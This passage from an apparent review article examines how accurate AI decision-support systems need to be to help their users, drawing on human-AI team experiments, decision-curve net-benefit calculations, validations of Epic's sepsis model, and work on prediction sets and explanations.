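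The positive predictive value avoids this difficulty because it leaves out correct rejections. The modifications roughly doubled the probe's predictive value, from 10.5% to 19.8%, or from about nine false alarms per real conflict to four. Controllers can easily relate that ratio to their work. But the reanalysis had found no threshold for predictive value, so nobody could say whether four false alarms per conflict was good enough.

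### Later experiments with AI advice

Newer experiments use machine-learning predictions instead of alarms. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues gave each of 300 people one of two tasks. Half used census data to judge whether a person had a high income, a task on which the AI was right about 84% of the time. The other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, a task on which the AI was right about 69% of the time. Within each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation.

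The system with 84% accuracy improved people's decisions, but the one with 69% accuracy made no significant difference, even though people working alone on that task were right only 63.7% of the time and would have gained about five percentage points by following its every prediction. Adding explanations had no conclusive effect with either system. Of the 200 people who received predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI was on the same cases, and 13 of those had the less accurate system.

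Alufaisan and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of their participants' accuracy. Each participant saw a random selection of 50 cases, so within each task the AI was more accurate for some people than for others, and those people tended to be more accurate too. Part of this relation may come from the difficulty of the cases rather than the advice, since someone who drew easy cases would have scored well alone, and so would the AI. The analysis can't separate the two explanations because the researchers left out the people who worked without AI.

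The broadest evidence that the user's own ability matters is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.54 of a standard deviation worse than the AI alone when the AI was the more accurate of the two, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was more accurate. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change how the combination compared with people alone or with the better of the two.

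Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. The AI helped both groups, but the review readers would have done better by copying it every time, while the bird classifiers did better with it than either they or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who are better than the AI also start with an advantage, because they can keep their accuracy by ignoring it, while people who are worse can match it only by always following it.

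As the break-even formula showed, a system can help people who are more accurate than it is if they spot enough of its errors. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers a person who forms an opinion, sees the advice and either keeps her answer or switches, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's. From its equation, it follows that the advice improves her accuracy when

odds that the system is right > odds that she is right × (F / T)

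Here T is how often she switches to correct advice when she was wrong, and F is how often she switches to wrong advice when she was right. If people are twice as likely to switch when the advice is correct, someone who is right 81% of the time would benefit from any system that is more than 68% accurate, and someone who is right 55% of the time from any system that is more than 38% accurate. An expert who is right 95% of the time would need a system that is more than 90% accurate. Under this model, no single threshold could fit all three people. The model describes the bird experiment only loosely, because the people classifying birds saw the AI's prediction together with the picture.

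Accuracy can matter less than whether users can tell which advice to believe. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 110 participants each worked with one of five AI advisers. Before receiving advice, the participants were right about 55% of the time. Four of the advisers were right 66% of the time, and the groups that used them reached between 67% and 78%, depending on how well the adviser's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The fifth adviser was right only 55% of the time, but its group also reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so small differences between groups mean little. Still, a rule requiring 70% accuracy would have excluded all five advisers.

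Accuracy above 70% does not guarantee that people will use advice well either. In the used-car pricing experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was right in 75% of cases, and a participant who overrode it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This was still better than chance, because with three correct outputs for every wrong one, random overriding would introduce three errors for each one it corrected. In one condition, participants overrode 32% of the correct advice and 44% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to spot errors, but they overrode the AI so often that they responded appropriately to its advice in only about 62% of cases.

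Even a very accurate aid doesn't remove this problem. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine her own judgement with the aid's. Performance was closest to the two least efficient models and well short of the ideal. It was much the same whether the aid gave only its answer or also showed how strong the evidence was. In one of the inefficient strategies they modelled, a person who disagrees with the aid in effect flips a coin. Team accuracy is then the average of the person's accuracy and the aid's, so the advice helps whenever the aid is more accurate than the person, but the team gains only half of the aid's advantage.

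### Support that scores below its users

*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) deliberately tested a system that was worse than its users. More than 400 people played an online game in which they drilled for hidden oil on three maps, choosing 25 squares on each. Their score was the oil they found minus an environmental penalty for drilling in forest. Most players had a system of low, medium or high accuracy that recommended where to drill next. Its recommendations alone would have earned 33, 48 and 74 points per turn respectively, and the people who had them earned 70, 75 and 77.

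Players with the system also did better than a control group without it, scoring 88 points against 80 on the easy map, 71 against 66 on the medium one and 62 against 61 on the hard one. These comparisons pool the three levels of accuracy, so they don't show that the weakest version helped. Players largely ignored that version after their first turn, and chose squares about as far from its recommendations as random ones. The control group had only 27 people. Players with the system also took about 50% longer per map (55 seconds instead of 37), and some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

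If the benefit is real, two features of the game help to explain it. The software had made 20 test drills of its own, so its recommendations gave the players information they didn't have. Wickens and Dixon excluded aids of this kind from their review, so the 70% figure doesn't cover a system that has information its user lacks. The players also saw the result of every drill immediately and had no deadline, so they could learn quickly which advice to ignore and lost little by ignoring it.

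The players' opinions distinguished good versions of the system from bad ones less clearly than their behaviour did. In a survey after the game, median acceptance differed by less than 5 points out of 40 between the best and worst versions, although players had hardly used the worst. A hospital or an army that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily keep a system whose advice its users rarely follow.

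### Why 70% is not a general standard

Most of the experiments behind the figure asked people to detect something, such as a weapon in a bag or an aircraft on a collision course. An aid for such a task gives an answer that is right or wrong, and its user can often look at the same data. There is no obvious way to score a recommended treatment or a ranked list of plans on the same scale. Solans and colleagues couldn't express their system's quality as a percentage of correct answers, because one drilling site was only better or worse than another.

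The participants are a further limitation. Only three of the FAA's 12 studies clearly used only participants with experience in the task: one used pilots, one experienced drivers and one certified air traffic controllers. Most of the rest used students. Rein and colleagues point out that novices start from a low level, which leaves an imperfect aid plenty of room to help. Controllers already perform well, and they might do worse with an aid that is right 80% or even 90% of the time. The one study of controllers found no harm and hardly any benefit at 67% accuracy, but it is too little evidence to settle the matter.

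The effect sizes also differ in whether they measure how accurately or how fast people did the task that the aid supported. In the drone study and two of the three flight studies, that task was not the user's main one. An aid could therefore pass the threshold by speeding up a minor task without improving the decision that matters most.

Improving a system beyond the accuracy at which its advice starts to help can still lower team accuracy if users double-count evidence or misjudge how far to trust it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports a simulation in which a rule for adjusting trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of team accuracy when the AI was strong and almost nothing when it was weak.

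Anyone who needs an accuracy figure for a particular system can get a better one by testing its intended users on their own task, first without the system and then with versions of different accuracy. Rein and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Conflict Probe. They found a criterion of 65% but declined to apply it, and recommended realistic air traffic control simulations that would vary the software's accuracy directly.

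## Setting the required accuracy from the costs of error

The engineers who improved Conflict Probe reduced its false alarms to four for every real conflict, but nobody could say whether that was good enough. It depends on how much good a correct warning does compared with the harm of a false one. If the good is more than about four times the harm, controllers gain by acting on the alerts. The same comparison sets the required accuracy for any system whose output leads someone to act or hold back.

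### The probability at which acting pays

Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be for treatment to be the better choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation, which starts by assigning a value to each of four outcomes.

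| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U1 | U2 |
| Not treated | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of acting rightly is B = U1 − U3, the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient. The harm of acting needlessly is H = U4 − U2, the difference it makes to a healthy one. If the probability of disease is p, then on average

value of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

value of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

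Treating is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two choices are equally good at the threshold probability

p = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient (B) is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one (H), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to express either in money or years of life.

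One way to find the ratio is to ask people when they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor says he would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. His threshold is therefore 10%, which makes a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

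The ratio can also come from evidence about the treatment. The 2019 guide gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 10%, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, so a better treatment lowers the accuracy that a warning system needs. The threshold doubles for a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack, according to the formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues give.

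### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to score a whole system. Suppose users act on every alert. Each hit then gains B and each false alarm loses H. Dividing the total by B and by the number of cases, n, gives

net benefit = hits / n − (false alarms / n) × p / (1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in hits per case, so a value of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven real events in every 100 cases with no false alarms. To be worth having, a system must have a higher net benefit than both never acting, which scores zero, and acting in every case.

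Take a system that monitors 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%, a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Silence | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18/116, or 15.5%. Accuracy is 90%, lower than the 98% of a system that never gives an alert.

The threshold determines whether this system has a higher net benefit than the silent one. At p = 5%, a false alarm offsets 1/19 of a hit, so net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098/19, or about +0.013. This is equivalent to finding 13 of the 20 events with no false alarms. At p = 20%, a false alarm offsets a quarter of a hit, so net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098/4, or about −0.007. People would then do worse by following this system's alerts than by having no system and never acting.

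The sign changes where the threshold equals the positive predictive value, 15.5%. Above that, the probability of an event after a typical alert is too low to justify acting. Two of the 884 cases without an alert (0.23%) contain an event. If the threshold were below 0.23%, even these cases would be risky enough to act on, and the best policy would be to act every time. The system is therefore worth following only when the threshold is between 0.23% and 15.5%.

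The upper limit gives a requirement that a buyer can write into a specification. With base rate b,

hit rate / false alarm rate > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − b) / b]

At a base rate of 2% and a threshold of 20%, the hit rate must be more than 12.25 times the false alarm rate. A system that catches 90% of events would need a false alarm rate below 7.3%, or below 35% if the threshold were 5%.

These calculations assume that nobody checks the alerts. Suppose instead that a nurse checks all 116 and acts on 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. On average, she acts on 16.2 real events and 29.4 false alarms, and net benefit at the 20% threshold rises from −0.007 to about +0.009. The same software now meets the requirement because she has the skill and time to reject most of its false alarms, but it would fail again if she had to act on every alert immediately.

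Her checks also take time, and Vickers and Elkin's method subtracts the burden of using the system from its net benefit. In this example, the checks are worthwhile as long as finding one event is worth more than the time about 13 checks take, which a ward short of nurses may not be able to assume.

### How the base rate changes the requirement

A system with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has an accuracy of 90% at any base rate. That accuracy is not enough to decide whether anyone should use the system, as the following calculations from the net benefit formula show.

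| Base rate | Alerts that are correct | Silent cases with an event | Best policy at p = 5% | Best policy at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% | Never act | Never act |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.23% | Follow the system | Never act |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | Follow the system | Follow the system |
| 40% | 86% | 6.9% | Always act | Follow the system |

When events are very rare, false alarms far outnumber correct alerts. At a base rate of 40%, in the bottom row, 86% of alerts are correct, but 6.9% of the cases the system doesn't flag also contain an event. Someone who should act at a risk of 5% should therefore act on every case, flagged or not, so the system's output wouldn't change her decision. If a developer demonstrates a product on a test set with many events and sells it for a task where they are rare, the buyer will get the results in a higher row of the table, where more of the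 alerts are false.

People also disagree about thresholds, so evaluators usually calculate net benefit over a range of them and plot the results as a decision curve. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues did this with data on 740 men who had biopsies after a blood test suggested prostate cancer. About a quarter had cancer. Using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy did better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers thought that most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, so using the model was the best policy for nearly all of them.

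Evaluators must set the plausible range of thresholds from the consequences of the decision, before anyone has seen the curve. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that it is backwards to find the thresholds at which the system looks good and then recommend them. If the system is best in only part of the plausible range, they would call its benefit unproven or limit its use to settings where those thresholds apply.

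### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past admissions to the University of Michigan's health system.

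Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis, a base rate of 6.6%. When a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, so it had 843 hits and 6,128 false alarms. The hit rate was 33%, the false alarm rate 17% and the positive predictive value 12%. Accuracy was about 80%, whereas a model that never gave an alert would have had an accuracy of 93%.

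The paper reports these counts but not the thresholds they imply. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, so following the model was the best policy only for a hospital whose threshold for acting was between 5.4% and 12.1%. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit was about 0.004, equivalent to finding four cases of sepsis per 1,000 stays with no false alarms.

Even that overstates the model's value, because it counts patients whom doctors had already recognised. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in good time. If an alert is useful only when treatment would otherwise come late, 2.6% of the alerts were useful. The benefit B has to be the improvement over what people would have done without the system, and there may have been no improvement for most of the patients the model correctly identified.

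Epic disputed the result. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company objected that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study at Prisma Health, a hospital group in South Carolina, that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic is right that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have detected fewer cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

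In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers also disagreed with Epic about the ground truth. He accepted that the company's own analysis wasn't wrong, but considered the billing codes it had used to decide who had sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The choice of sepsis definition still affects a model's measured accuracy. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The base rate of sepsis was 2.9% by the definition most common in research, 2.0% by one designed for public health surveillance and 1.2% by one based on American quality reporting. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases by the research definition, 11.4% of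 the alerts were correct. By the quality-reporting definition, 6.8% of alerts were correct. A hospital that sets an accuracy requirement therefore has to specify which definition of sepsis it uses.

Epic released that second version in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. They set the alert threshold separately for each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

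| Health system | Base rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that were correct | Alert score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 35 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same hit rate, only 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct. The base rate again accounts for much of the difference between sites. Oregon had twice Emory's false alarm rate, but about the same share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was nearly twice as common there. MetroHealth had the lowest false alarm rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory.

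If a hospital's threshold for acting were 10%, the alerts would be worth following at all four sites. At 20%, they would not be worth following in Michigan, and their benefits and harms would roughly balance at MetroHealth. The threshold depends on what the alert triggers. Giving antibiotics to a patient who doesn't need them does more harm than sending a nurse to the bedside, so an alert can justify a nurse's visit but not antibiotics. The researchers recommend such bedside screening to sort real cases from false alarms.

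The figures may overstate the new model's performance, because doctors could see its alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

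All these figures count a hospital stay once, however many alerts it produces, but doctors receive the alerts one at a time. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways in 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, using the second version without local tuning. Counted by stay, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alarms for each correct alert. Counted hour by hour, with a prediction correct only if sepsis began within the next eight hours, the figure was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct alert. By the threshold formula, responding to every hourly alert is worthwhile only if a correct alert does more than 24 times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

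Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it made the model little better than guessing at ranking patients by risk. The chance that a patient about to develop sepsis had a higher score than one who wasn't fell from 62% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. They think the likely reason is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then hides the later alert that would have been timely.

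### Advice on some cases only

A system that fails the requirement overall may still meet it if it shows only its highest-scoring alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 116 alerts and a 20% threshold for acting, suppose that the 30 highest-scoring alerts include 12 of the events and the other 86 include six. Showing all 116 gives a net benefit of −0.007. Showing only the top 30 raises it to 0.012 − 0.018/4, or +0.0075, which makes the system useful.

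However, the number of missed events rises from two to eight. It may be worth referring the 86 doubtful cases to a person for a check, since 7% of them contain an event. That rate is too low to justify acting immediately, but a check is less burdensome than acting. If a check reliably finds the event and its burden is a twentieth of the benefit of finding one, the threshold for checking is 5%, which these cases exceed. The same formula can therefore set two cut-offs, one for acting and a lower one for referral. The screen should distinguish referred cases from those the system classifies as safe.

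Software that names an answer can abstain in a similar way, by referring the cases it is least confident about to its user. This improves accuracy only if she is better than the software on those cases, which her average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a system is right on 95% of the half of cases where it is most confident and 65% of the rest, or 80% overall, and its user is right 75% of the time unaided. She follows the system on the confident half and decides the rest alone. If she is equally good at both halves, the combination is right 85% of the time. If the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for her, and she is right on 85% of the first half and 65% of the second, the combination is right only 80% of the time, the same as the system alone.

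Researchers call this division of work algorithmic triage. The classifier handles a given fraction of the cases, and a rule sends the rest to human experts. In decision support, the person still makes every decision, so the rule controls when she sees advice.

All these schemes fail if the system's confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often events occur. The 2019 guide to decision curves gives the example of a cancer model whose predicted risks are all divided by ten. The model still ranks patients exactly as well as before, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. The guide also cites a real prostate model that underestimated risk so much that biopsying every man with a raised blood test would have been better than using the model.

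Some products give scores that aren't probabilities. Epic's sepsis scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants an alert at a 20% risk has to find the corresponding score from its own patients' data, and that score may be quite different at another hospital. In the four-site study, the threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

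### Prediction sets

When a system gives advice only some of the time, the user still has to judge whether to believe it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design that removes this judgement. The system shows a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the user must choose one of them.

The software builds the list from the scores a classifier gives each possible answer. It always includes the answer with the highest score, and adds any other answer that scores at least 1 − λ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a rash and gives eczema 0.50, psoriasis 0.30, ringworm 0.15 and scabies 0.05. With λ = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25 and the list contains eczema and psoriasis. With λ = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.10 and the list also includes ringworm. At λ = 0 the list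 is a single recommendation, and at λ = 1 it contains every possible answer, so the doctor must decide as if she had no system.

A short list makes her task easier but is more likely to omit the right answer. Conformal prediction can control that risk. The developer looks up the scores that the classifier gave to the correct answers in a set of past cases, and picks a cut-off that about 95% of those scores reach. If each new list includes every answer that reaches the cut-off, it will contain the correct one about 95% of the time, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones. A weak classifier can meet the same standard with longer lists. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues instead searched for the percentage at which the experts would be most accurate. In simulations, their system could help the experts even when the classifier was not very accurate.

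Lists of this kind are already in use in medicine. Google built a tool that suggests several possible skin conditions from photographs and the patient's history. A study by Jain and others found that the tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

### A cap on the harm

Forcing people to choose from a list can cause errors they would not have made alone. If the rash is ringworm and the list contains only eczema and psoriasis, a doctor who would have recognised ringworm has to give a wrong answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. Average accuracy can hide it, because the system may prevent more errors than it causes. Their method lets the buyer cap the share of all cases in which this harm occurs.

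The developer first collects n cases with known answers and records what people decide on them without help. For each value of λ, the developer then counts the cases in which the person was right and the list would have left out the correct answer. If k is that count and α is the cap, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Any larger λ also satisfies the cap, since longer lists leave out fewer correct answers. The developer can then choose the permitted λ that makes people most accurate.

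Suppose there are 199 cases and the cap is 5%. Up to nine harmful omissions are allowed, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. If there are 24 harmful omissions at λ = 0.5, 14 at λ = 0.7, nine at λ = 0.8 and four at λ = 0.9, the buyer can choose 0.8 or 0.9 of these settings. A cap of 1% allows only one omission, so none of the four settings meets it.

This calculation does not require anyone to use the system on real patients, because it assumes that someone who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Under that assumption, the system can lead that person to a wrong answer only by omitting the right one. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can confirm it, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time with both lists.

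Straitouri and colleagues also offer a version with a weaker assumption, which experiments can test: people on average do at least as well with the shorter list. Some people may then go from right to wrong even though the list contains the correct answer, as long as at least as many go from wrong to right. The number harmed this way can't exceed the number who were wrong on their own, so the method adds that whole number to its upper estimate of harm. The estimate is often far too high. For example, at λ = 1 the system changes nothing and does no harm, but the upper estimate would be 23% for people who are right 77% of the time on their own.

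The researchers tested the first version on the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. At the noise level they report most fully, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the five classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%. The researchers used a tenth of the data to choose the permitted settings and the rest to measure harm, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. They used caps of 1% and 5%.

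The permitted settings usually kept harm below the cap. They were often stricter than necessary because counts from small samples are uncertain, but less so with more data. Every setting below λ = 1 did some harm. With a cap of 1%, the setting that made people most accurate did not meet the cap with any of the classifiers, so a buyer can't have both the highest accuracy and almost no harm, at least on this task.

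People's accuracy with the lists was partly predicted, because that data set contained only unaided answers. A second data set measured it more directly, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had chosen from lists. Their accuracy differed somewhat from the predictions but followed the same pattern. Both data sets use the same kind of noisy photograph, so neither shows how large the trade-off would be in medical diagnosis.

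Unlike a plain confidence threshold, the cap doesn't require calibrated scores. It relies on a count of what happened in known cases, so bad scores lead to longer lists, not to more harm than the cap allows. It requires that new cases come from the same population as the old ones and that the recorded answers are correct. If a hospital starts to see different patients or hires less experienced doctors, the old count no longer applies. The calculation also doesn't cover doctors who may choose an answer outside the list, but forbidding this is hard to reconcile with the FDA's position that supporting software may not direct a professional's judgement.

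The cap is also an average, so a system can meet a 5% cap overall while harming far more than 5% of decisions about some group of patients. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this. The cap also treats all errors as equally bad. Leaving out ringworm when the alternative is eczema counts the same as leaving out a melanoma, so a buyer who considers one of these mistakes worse would have to weight them before setting the cap.

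## Matching explanations to the people who use the system

Prediction sets prevent errors by restricting users' choices. Explanations leave users free to choose, and should help them accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Many explanations instead lead users to accept both correct and wrong advice more often. Whether that improves their decisions depends on how accurate the system is.

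For a yes/no decision, if q is the system's accuracy, an explanation raises team accuracy when

q × (rise in correct advice accepted) > (1 − q) × (rise in wrong advice accepted)

Suppose an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points. Team accuracy rises by six points if the system is right 80% of the time and falls by two points if it is right 40% of the time. The explanation hasn't helped anyone spot an error in either case, and a manager could get the same result by telling staff to follow the system more often. With more than two possible answers, accepting wrong advice reduces accuracy by less than the formula implies, because some people who reject it would pick another wrong answer.

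Vaccaro and colleagues' review found no significant average effect of explanations, but this average could hide large effects in opposite directions, so evaluators need both acceptance rates.

### What users must know to check an explanation

Each kind of explanation gives the user something different to check.

| Explanation | What the user sees | What she must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | The inputs that most affected the output | Which inputs should matter in this case, and in which direction |
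| Similar cases | Past cases with known outcomes | Whether the resemblance matters for this decision |
| Highlighted image | The regions that most affected the output | What those regions should look like |
| Text | Reasons in sentences | Enough to compare each statement with the data |
| Confidence | A probability for one or more answers | How often such probabilities have been right |
| Evidence for and against | Support for each possible answer | How much each piece of evidence should count, and what is missing |

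A highlighted image shows where the software found something, but not what it found. One way to make one is to cover a small square of the picture, measure how much the software's score changes, and repeat this across the whole picture. The squares that change the score most when covered get the brightest colours. A radiologist can look at a bright patch of lung and judge whether it is diseased, but a patient learns almost nothing from it.

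Users don't need to know the subject to understand a confidence score, but the score is useful only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Text explanations are the easiest to read, but they may be harder to check than some other kinds.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguish three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the software actually reached its output, plausible if people find it convincing, and correct if what it says about the case is true. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. It may also correctly describe a shadow on an X-ray but accompany the wrong diagnosis.

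### Specialists and non-specialists

Specialists are better at rejecting wrong advice, but they still accept a lot of it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI.

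Each doctor received wrong advice in two cases. Of the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Of the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Radiologists were therefore correct in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 38%.

Two cases per doctor are too few to establish Gaube and colleagues' conclusion that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled in each case, a quarter would get both cases wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled, so a hospital can't use CVs to select doctors who resist bad advice.

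The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as often. Both groups had particular trouble when the disease was in a place doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. An explanation that directs the reader to such a place might help more than one that justifies the diagnosis. In a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and others found that visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't radiologists when the advice was correct.

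People with no training may not distinguish correct AI answers from wrong ones at all. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was right, people who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 42% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right switched to the wrong answer 46% of the time.

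Chen and colleagues then added a different kind of support for each of six groups of 18 people. In their abstract they credit text explanations with improving accuracy, but in their results they credit visual ones. They consistently report a benefit only from showing confidence levels.

### When explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

Explanations can make even trained professionals more likely to accept wrong advice. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, tested this with 87 optometrists, who often have to decide whether a patient with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, needs to see a specialist. The optometrists chose between referring the patient within three months, referring in three to twelve months, and not referring yet. The researchers based the correct answer on whether and when each patient later had surgery.

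Each optometrist judged five cases alone and then five with each of three versions of the AI. One version gave only a recommendation. Another also listed the three factors that had most influenced the recommendation, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres, but did not show how much each had counted. The third showed a scorecard with the points each measurement added or removed and the recommendation for each range of totals. Each version was right in four of the five cases.

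| | Alone | Recommendation only | Top three factors | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Correct advice accepted | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Median time per case | 35 s | 28 s | 33 s | 33 s |

The paper does not report the figures for correct advice, which are estimated here from its overall agreement rates. By these estimates, the optometrists accepted wrong advice at least as readily as correct advice in every version. The AI improved their decisions because it was right much more often than they were, not because they used it selectively. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 80% of the time.

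The list of top factors significantly increased acceptance of wrong advice, from 77% to 92%, probably because the factors were true but not enough to show whether the advice was right. An optometrist can confirm that the nerve fibre layer is thin and still not know whether the patient needs surgery within three months. The scorecard gave the highest accuracy, but the differences in accuracy between the three versions were not statistically significant.

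The acceptance rates for wrong advice are less certain than they look. Each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per version, drawn from four cases that the researchers chose because two different models had got them wrong. Such cases may mislead people too. The optometrists also did the unaided cases first every time, so practice may explain some of their improvement with AI.

Kayser and colleagues examined wrong advice more closely. They showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. The participants could all read X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants said whether it was present. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heatmap (a highlighted image), a quarter with text, and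 a quarter with both.

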